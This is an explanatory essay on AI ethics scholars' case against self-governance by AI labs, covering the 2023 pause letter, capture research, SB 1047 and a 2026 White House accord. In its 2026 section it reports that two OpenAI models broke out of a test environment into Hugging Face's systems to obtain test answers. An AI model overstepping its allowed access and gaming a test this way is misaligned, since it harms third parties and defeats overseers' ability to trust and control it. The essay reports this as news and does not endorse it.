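# AI ethics scholars' case against letting AI labs and safety researchers govern AI

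## What did the authors of "Stochastic Parrots" object to in the 2023 call for a pause?

Since 2023, a group of AI ethics scholars has argued that AI labs and AI safety researchers should not set the rules for advanced AI. AI ethics scholars study the harms of AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The group includes the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell; the linguist Emily Bender; Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal; and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York. The labs are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most advanced models. AI safety researchers warn about the future dangers of advanced AI and work to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control.

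Scientists had set rules for their own work before. In 1974 leading biologists called a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments with a new technique, splicing genes from one organism into another. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast to decide how to handle it. They agreed to resume most of the work, with containment matched to the estimated hazard, and the US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on their recommendations. The organisers kept weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, followed that precedent by gathering AI researchers at Asilomar and publishing 23 non-binding principles for AI.

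Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team when they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) with Bender and Bender's doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a language model that strings words together by probability without any grasp of meaning. Bender (2022) later listed the paper's concerns: the environmental and financial costs of ever larger models, poorly documented training data full of dominant viewpoints, and fluent text that can reproduce oppression or mislead readers. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She left in December 2020 and told MIT Technology Review (2020) that month that she worried about retaliation against her team. Mitchell left in February 2021. Gebru says that Google fired her. According to TIME, Google said that Gebru resigned and that it fired Mitchell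 for violating its code of conduct.

### The letter and the reply

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the labs could not manage this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not want to stop AI research in general. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. They wrote, as their critics might have, that decisions about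 AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its first footnote began by citing the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

The paper's four authors answered on 31 March, on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) liked FLI's proposals for provenance systems, which record where an image or text came from, and for watermarking, which marks machine-made content so that people can recognise it. They had proposed such measures themselves in 2021. But they wrote that these good ideas "are overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

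They then listed harms that they said the letter did not address. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a handful of firms. Synthetic media reproduce systems of oppression and damage the information people rely on. Power is becoming concentrated among a few people, which worsens inequality.

The four blamed this neglect on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. They called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm, and they described FLI as broadly aligned with a vision of the future in which enhanced posthumans colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", which they said exaggerates what the systems can do and treats them as persons. They argued that such language leads readers to trust the output too easily and lose sight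 of the companies responsible for it.

They wanted regulation to compel companies to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. They also held that builders should be responsible for making their tools safe and accountable for what the tools produce. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* also lists preventing exploitative labour practices among the aims of regulation.

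The four agreed with FLI that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI. They also objected to leaving those decisions to academics enjoying an AI boom, because many of them depend on Silicon Valley's money. This is a charge of academic capture, meaning industry influence over what researchers study and say. The four wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants who face "digital border walls", women whom authorities force to wear particular clothing, workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies take for profit, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. They also rejected the premise that society must adapt to whatever the labs build. They called the race to larger models "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling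 for a pause on AI development*.

The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the reply suggests. Both wanted binding rules and wanted developers held responsible for harm. The charge that FLI had ignored every present harm also goes a little too far, since FLI did ask in its letter whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". The charge is fair for data workers and artists, whom the letter doesn't mention. FLI wanted regulators in the long run, but it left the drafting of the safety protocols to labs and independent experts, with no role for any of the people the reply listed as affected.

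Gebru later extended the attack on longtermism to related movements and their origins. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, she and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarizes their argument that Anglo-American eugenics is the source of the values behind the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above human level. They also argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices survive in the movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses the pair of the genetic fallacy, since an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*,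 grants that many people in Silicon Valley share unspoken assumptions, but objects to treating everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about whether AI might drive humanity extinct within decades, a factual question that the history of eugenics can't help answer. That history may still help explain whose futures a movement imagines. Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on this history. They say engineers can test a system built for a specified use, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like "AGI" for safety, according to the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted.

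In May 2023, sixteen women and nonbinary experts published another open letter, which objected to the narrow range of people quoted in the public debate about AI. Their objection would hold even if every warning about extinction were correct.

### Four claims

That independence matters, because the scholars' case consists of four claims which people on both sides tend to run together:

- The distraction claim is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harm.
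- The industry-interest claim is that self-governance serves the companies. Self-governance here means rules that the developers of a technology write, apply and judge themselves, with no outside body able to compel them. Gebru made the point bluntly in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported: "companies are not just going to self-regulate".
- The hype claim is that the feared dangers are largely exaggeration, and that the exaggeration makes the products look more powerful than they are.
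- The claim about who should decide is that affected communities, the people who bear a system's effects, should have power over it.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. FLI, for example, feared loss of control but also rejected rule by tech leaders. If the models turned out to be as dangerous as FLI fears, the hype claim would be wrong, but the argument for taking the rules out of the companies' hands would be stronger.

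The critics often make several of these claims together. Mitchell made a claim about interests when she told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter set out priorities and a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", whose major donors include the Musk Foundation. Her next sentence was about distraction: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Showing that a warning suits a donor does not show that it distracted anyone from other issues.

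### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harm?

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender made the distraction claim in Scientific American in 2023. The existing dangers they listed include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Few safety researchers would deny that these things happen. They dispute whether warnings of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future) make people less concerned about such harms.

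There is now good experimental evidence on whether talk of existential risk distracts the general public from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style even, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

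Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the distraction claim held at this level, people who had just read about extinction would rate the immediate harms lower. The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines on those ratings. The p-values are corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69.

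| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2024) | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| 2 (May 2024) | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 (May 2024) | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 (June 2024) | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 (June 2024) | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 (June 2024) | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
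| 3 (June 2024) | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only evidence of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2, which was of borderline statistical significance and was not reproduced in Study 3. Study 3's published coefficient and uncorrected p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not with one as large as Study 2's. The headlines did raise belief in AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Respondents in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

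So the simple version of the distraction claim, in which a frightened public forgets about bias and job losses, looks wrong. But the experiments are weak evidence about the effects of years of heavy coverage, because participants read only five headlines once and answered straight afterwards. The rating scales also let respondents say they were very worried about everything. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes herself claimed only that people can talk about distant dangers without "automatically" losing sight of present ones.

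Another set of message tests makes the simple version even less plausible, though it also gives the critics some support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Jobs and children did best. A theme that moves people so little is unlikely to crowd out the others. But a critic could reasonably say that a campaign that leads with extinction wastes its share of public attention on the message least likely to bring people into politics.

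But the scholars were mostly writing about institutions, which have limited time and money. A survey respondent can rate ten different worries highly, while a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as persons, makes the same distinction: the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Experiments with headlines can't answer that question, whatever their sample size.

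Existential risk did reach the political agenda. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, records that the subject had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is less clear whether it displaced other concerns. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed each premise of the argument that it did and judged the argument largely unsupported. (Risto Uuk works at FLI, which has a stake in the answer.) Their best evidence comes from legislation. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald,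 who found that Google searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown while existential risk was in the news, and that AI ethics organisations were still getting funded.

This is decent evidence that attention to present harm did not collapse. It is weaker evidence against the claim the scholars need, that present harm would have received more attention without the talk of extinction. Interest in nearly everything about AI rose after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so attention to discrimination or working conditions could have risen and still have risen less than it otherwise would have. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator who cares most about bias might put cleaner training data first, while one who cares most about extinction might think that pointless. They also concede that the UK summit emphasised existential risk, but reply that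 an international meeting naturally takes up global problems. That is a fair defence of one summit, though it would be less convincing if every high-level meeting made the same choice.

The other open question is whether funding for long-term risk draws resources away from work on present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. AlgorithmWatch is an advocacy group that works mainly on present harms, but it also takes long-term risks seriously. The funding is a diversion only if the donors would otherwise have paid for work such as audits of hiring software or legal help for data workers, and many donors who fund work on extinction came to AI because of that risk. Diversion is more plausible in public budgets, where a government has to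 divide a fixed sum for AI oversight, or in the careers of young researchers, who go where the jobs are.

The scholars' suspicion of FLI in particular has held up less well. In the spring of 2026 the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) published a letter from a coalition that included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The coalition asked lawmakers to protect workers from employers' use of AI, including from discrimination. FLI added its name by 7 May, after the letter had gone to Congress. Signing late took little effort and doesn't show where FLI's money and staff time go, but it suggests that talk of extinction had not crowded out all of FLI's concern for harms at work.

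## How is self-governance said to serve the industry, and what is the evidence?

Talk of extinction could help the companies that build AI even if it doesn't draw attention away from present harms. The argument that it does help them grew out of an older one about academic capture, which Whittaker (2021) made in *The Steep Cost of Capture* a year before ChatGPT appeared. Whittaker had led a research group at Google and co-founded the AI Now Institute.

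In 2012 AlexNet, a program for recognising objects in photographs, beat its rivals by running a known kind of network on graphics chips with a very large set of images. In Whittaker's view, the celebrated advances of the following decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from scientific breakthroughs. A few large companies own both, so academics who want to study the leading systems need data or computing power from those companies. In a later thread, she wrote that academics can pay the full rate for computing, which no university can afford at the largest scale, or get it cheaply by tying themselves to a company.

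Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists some of the ties she had in mind. Companies sponsor doctoral students and open offices on campus, and Amazon partnered with the US National Science Foundation to define "fairness" in AI. An academic whose students, computer time or next job depend on a company has reason to prefer questions the company likes, even if nobody gives an order. This gives the companies influence over what the public knows about AI as well as over AI itself. Shah (2025), in *The steep cost of capture*, a blog post about the essay, adds that academics who look impartial help the industry win public money for AI, and that most of that money goes back to the same companies.

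By 2024 industry produced 90% of notable AI models, according to AI Index figures cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) explain in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* that academics' own habits deepen their dependence on industry. Reviewers ask for large-scale experiments and benchmarks reward large models, so a publishable result comes to cost more than most universities can afford. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that groups without industrial-scale computing can study smaller models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its best ones. This limit on oversight matters a great deal if the company is also judging its own safety.

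Evidence that companies punish dissent is more mixed. Whittaker compares them with the US military, which had power over dissenting scientists during the Cold War because it funded much of American science. In 1986, when many academics were refusing to work on the missile-defence programme known as Star Wars, the Pentagon's head of research, Donald Hicks, said he didn't want Pentagon money going to scientists who publicly rejected the department's aims. In 1992 the Army accused a critic of the programme of falsifying credentials. The obvious modern counterpart is Google's treatment of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors. Reuters also reported in December 2020 that Google had told some of its scientists to strike a positive tone in their papers.

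Critics outside the companies have more resources than the comparison suggests. Biometric Update reported that five foundations had given DAIR $3.7 million by the end of 2021. That is enough to pay scholars to write about AI, but far too little to train and test a leading model.

Shah accepts the call for independent research but objects that large models are useful because they keep improving with more computing power. Varoquaux and colleagues dispute this for many tasks, such as analysing medical images, where they found that performance levels off as models grow. The capture argument doesn't require them to be right, because researchers would depend even more on whoever owns the computers if scale works as well as Shah thinks.

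Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, thinks that releasing models openly does not reduce the concentration of power, because anyone who wants to build or run one at scale still needs huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure. She grants that outsiders learn something from inspecting an open model and its training data.

### From research money to warnings of catastrophe

Whittaker extended the argument to AI catastrophe in interviews. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes one with Slate, in which she objected that existential-risk arguments imply society should wait to act until AI threatens the most privileged people, although it already harms low-wage workers and marginalised groups. Such a delay would suit companies whose business depends on those harms going unregulated. In *Open Source* she added that executives and politicians accept fantastical claims about AI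 without questioning them because they fear looking ignorant or falling behind.

By October 2026 she was rejecting the warnings outright. In *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* (Mohan, 2026), a BBC interview published in Portuguese, she says they have no scientific basis and that careless use is the more immediate danger. Her example was a CNN report about a chatbot that US intelligence services used. It allegedly invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and the United States prepared a military response. She argued that a system that makes such a mistake can't be superintelligent. This is a fair point against the marketing, and it casts doubt on predictions of a disaster caused by superintelligence. But her example also gives people a reason to worry about a war started by a faulty AI system, which is among the catastrophes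 that many AI safety researchers want to prevent.

Gebru ties the warnings to self-governance more directly. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her accusing Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent and lobbying for "self-policing" to escape liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. On this account, a warning helps a company by making its product look powerful and making the company look like the only body competent to control it.

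The AI Now Institute looks at the industry's power in the wider economy. Its 2023 landscape report, *Confronting Tech Power*, by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, identified three advantages of the largest companies: their data, computing power, and standing as strategic assets in America's rivalry with China. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, argued that the chatbot boom had strengthened those advantages. Cloud providers rent computing to everyone else who builds AI, and they can put their own AI into software that businesses already use. They also gain from the construction of data centres even if AI disappoints. Shah had cited OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that newcomers can compete with established companies. AI Now answers that Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic.

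According to the AI Now Institute, two ways of talking about the future protect this position. One is to describe a messy set of technologies as a single, imminent and inevitable event, AGI, so that objections to any particular product seem petty. The other is to invoke a race with China, which makes restraint look dangerous. AI Now compares the effect to calling someone unpatriotic for blocking the Manhattan Project. AI Now's *Big tech enters the war business* quotes its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who calls the national-security argument a cover for concentrating more power and funding.

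There is good evidence that the race argument serves the industry, because companies use it to ask for subsidies and lighter rules. But warnings of extinction usually lead to the opposite conclusion. People who fear losing control of AI have a reason to slow down, as FLI asked in its 2023 letter, while those who fear losing to China have a reason to speed up. AI Now's case against the race argument therefore doesn't count against AI safety researchers who want the race to stop.

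### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to catalogue the industry's methods. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. They also drew on research into how tobacco, oil and drug companies had influenced their regulators. They identified 27 mechanisms in five categories.

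| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials moving between government and companies, or owning stakes in firms they regulate |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through industry consortia, enlisting small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
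| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, hyping technology, playing down harms, posing as a guardian of ethics |

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had already made. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around four events: the UK's AI summit and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act in 2023 and early 2024, the Seoul summit of 2024, and the Paris summit of 2025. Two researchers read each article separately and settled their differences.

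They recorded 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common categories were epistemic and discourse influence and elusion of law. Elusion of law mainly involved violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Eleven of the Reuters stories contained no capture mechanism. Reuters stories averaged about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and about three around the Paris summit.

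In 49 of the 100 articles, the researchers also found arguments that people used to justify capture. The table lists four of the most common arguments and the share of articles containing each. Appeals to national interest, including the "AI race", ranked third overall, behind complaints about red tape.

| Argument | All 100 articles | 25 from the experts' collection | 75 from Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
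| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | 15% | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 12% | 24% | 8% |
| Inconsistent rules | 7% | 12% | 5% |

Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and the articles they used could not have shown it. The experts had deliberately collected stories about capture, and the team chose the Reuters stories partly by looking for words such as "OpenAI", "CEO" and "antitrust" in the titles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters, so the choice of articles made a large difference. Assigning mechanisms to articles also required much judgement. Before they compared notes, the two readers of an article had picked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 cases and had none in common in 35.

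Birhane and colleagues also count as capture some conduct that doesn't fit the term's usual meaning. A company that breaks copyright law is behaving badly, but it doesn't capture anyone by doing so. If regulators served the company, it would have less need to break the law.

The kinds of argument companies made matter more than the total for testing the claim that warnings of catastrophe help the industry avoid regulation. None of the eleven arguments the team identified is a warning of catastrophe, even though the sample covers the UK summit, where extreme risks were high on the agenda. The leading arguments are ones that almost any industry makes against regulation. The closest to Gebru's charge is the call for self-regulation through voluntary pledges, which was one of the less common. The study is therefore decent evidence that companies resist binding rules, but poor evidence that they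 do so by frightening people. An AI ethics scholar could reply that companies frighten people earlier, when politicians are deciding which problems to discuss, and that reports on particular disputes would miss this.

### Who sets the agenda?

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues looked for that earlier kind of influence by interviewing 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies officials consider, and 13 described advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, and nine mentioned managing the information that reaches officials. Seven thought that officials defer to the industry because of its status, and seven mentioned influence over the media. On media influence, Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the *New York Times*'s AI coverage in which 67% of quotations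 came from commercial tech companies and 6% from civil society.

Wei's experts worried mainly that there would be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. The last is close to what the AI ethics scholars fear, since a government could regulate catastrophic risk without regulating discrimination. But these are the impressions of 17 people, and the number who mention a channel doesn't measure how well it works.

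*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in *First Monday*, traces the AI safety field to overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk, which grew with the help of large sums of money. The paper examines four places where the field recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations and bring the field's assumptions with them. A field that grows this way will mostly attract people who already share its priorities. Someone who comes to AI through labour rights or racial discrimination has fewer ways to enter, and a data worker or a migrant under surveillance has fewer still.

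The two studies suggest different explanations for the prominence of extinction risk. Wei's experts described companies pursuing their interests, while Ahmed and colleagues described people with a moral conviction who would probably worry about extinction even if they gained nothing from it. The two groups overlap. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million and took a seat on its board. But a sincere believer should respond differently to a proposed binding safety law than a company using that worry to serve its interests.

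### California's safety bill

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement on extinction risk that OpenAI's Sam Altman had signed. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a cyberattack.

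OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules instead. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators removed a planned new agency and most of the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The bill passed, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

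This supports the AI ethics scholars' view of the companies. OpenAI fought SB 1047, a bill meant to reduce the risk Altman had warned of, using the argument that tops Birhane's list. Even Anthropic, which came closest to supporting the bill, first got it weakened. But the bill is also strong evidence against treating AI safety researchers and labs as a single interest, because the safety advocates wanted outside audits and legal liability, which are the opposite of self-governance. The bill also doesn't look like a way to shut out small competitors, since it exempted anyone who couldn't spend $100 million on a model.

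Lobbying in Europe seems to have hurt both the safety and ethics camps. Birhane and colleagues cite documents, obtained by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, that describe tech companies reducing safety obligations in European AI rules and pushing aside concerns about human rights and discrimination.

Even if every warning helped the companies, the warnings could still be true. A firm that sells burglar alarms profits from talk of burglary, and burglars do exist. But the companies' interest makes their warnings weak evidence. If a company would warn of a danger whether or not it was real, its warning should hardly change anyone's estimate of that danger. People then need evidence from somebody with less to gain. Whittaker's older argument is strong on this point, because the companies control much of the computing power and access that an independent tester would need.

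Several commentators in September 2026 distrusted AI companies but still took the danger seriously. Newton (2026) wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* that people could reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing and regulatory capture, but that the companies' warnings still deserved attention. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.) In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) wanted readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become cover for entrenching American labs. Fight for the Future, which published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), is a digital rights group that has campaigned for years against AI in surveillance and warfare. Its director, Evan Greer, rejected self-regulation and called for strict laws that would hold companies accountable for the harm they have already done and prevent future harm.

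## Do the events of 2026 bear the critics out?

Two of the scholars' four claims imply predictions about 2026. If the feared dangers are mostly hype, AI systems should have continued to be weaker than their makers advertised. If self-governance serves the companies, a serious accident should have led to promises that nobody can enforce.

The accident happened in July. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face did so days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing, and had already gone to law enforcement.

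On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed. The signatories were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace" progress across the leading labs, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

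The signatories turned to the government because of a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals without removing the danger. So each lab keeps going unless somebody can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to it. This is a good argument against self-governance, and it comes from the companies' own staff. It is also convenient for executives, who can use it to call for a slowdown without slowing down their own labs.

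The labs did make some sacrifices. In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). (Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before the Axios article. By then Amodei was among the most outspoken executives calling for a slowdown. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns.

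### The White House accord

The next day President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. It has four commitments, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. The signatories gave no dates in September. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that in December they agreed on some with a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence.

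| Commitment in September | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, covering areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the assessment |
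| An independent committee of the company's board to oversee all this | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking or had promised some of the accord's steps. The signatories did leave open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time".

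The external auditor is the best part of the accord, but it is much weaker than it sounds. Each company picks and pays its own auditor, a committee of the company's board receives the findings, and no outside body can compel the company to act on them. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but American law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and a regulator can punish an auditor who does the job badly.

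The accord also leaves out nearly everything the AI ethics scholars care about. The areas it names are ones that worry AI safety researchers, and the quoted commitments don't mention discrimination, working conditions or the use of artists' work. Trump said the executives had also agreed to ease local opposition to data centres by giving more money to schools or cutting energy costs. Those measures could help people living nearby, but they give them no say over whether a data centre is built.

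### What the critics said

Gebru responded on 1 October in a Democracy Now! interview, accusing the companies of seeking "self-policing" to escape existing law. Trump had used the same term two days earlier, when he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also said the companies would be "policing each other". Gebru also thinks the claims of existential risk are overblown, according to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). The day before the signing, Truthout, which later republished Goodman's interview, ran an essay in which the computer scientist Talia Ringer argued that companies must not "launder responsibility for tools they created".

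This warning about language is useful because journalists and researchers often say that a model "went rogue" or "escaped", which makes the model sound responsible. But OpenAI built the models, chose the test and ran the test environment. If an employee's badly secured experiment had broken into another firm's computers, most people would blame the employee or the company.

In November Gebru set out a theory of why rich men keep warning about a technology they fund. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that the warnings contain a coded message that AI will bring a utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She said that when she asked Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, he answered that climate change would not kill every single human. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic had intensified this rhetoric because they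 were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts, but she then added that they were using it as an excuse not to sell shares.

The theory explains a good deal about how the companies present themselves. But if fear of AI is both a way to sell shares and an excuse for not selling them, neither outcome could count against the theory. It also doesn't easily explain warnings that the companies did not want the public to hear. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported, citing company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. Those emails can't have been marketing, because the staff weren't writing for customers.

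Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute takes a more careful position. According to a summary on the institute's *Press* page, Khlaaf told WIRED in November that real concerns about AI safety should be kept separate from unsubstantiated claims about extinction. Khlaaf also pointed out that risk assessment is an established field with its own rigorous standards and methods.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

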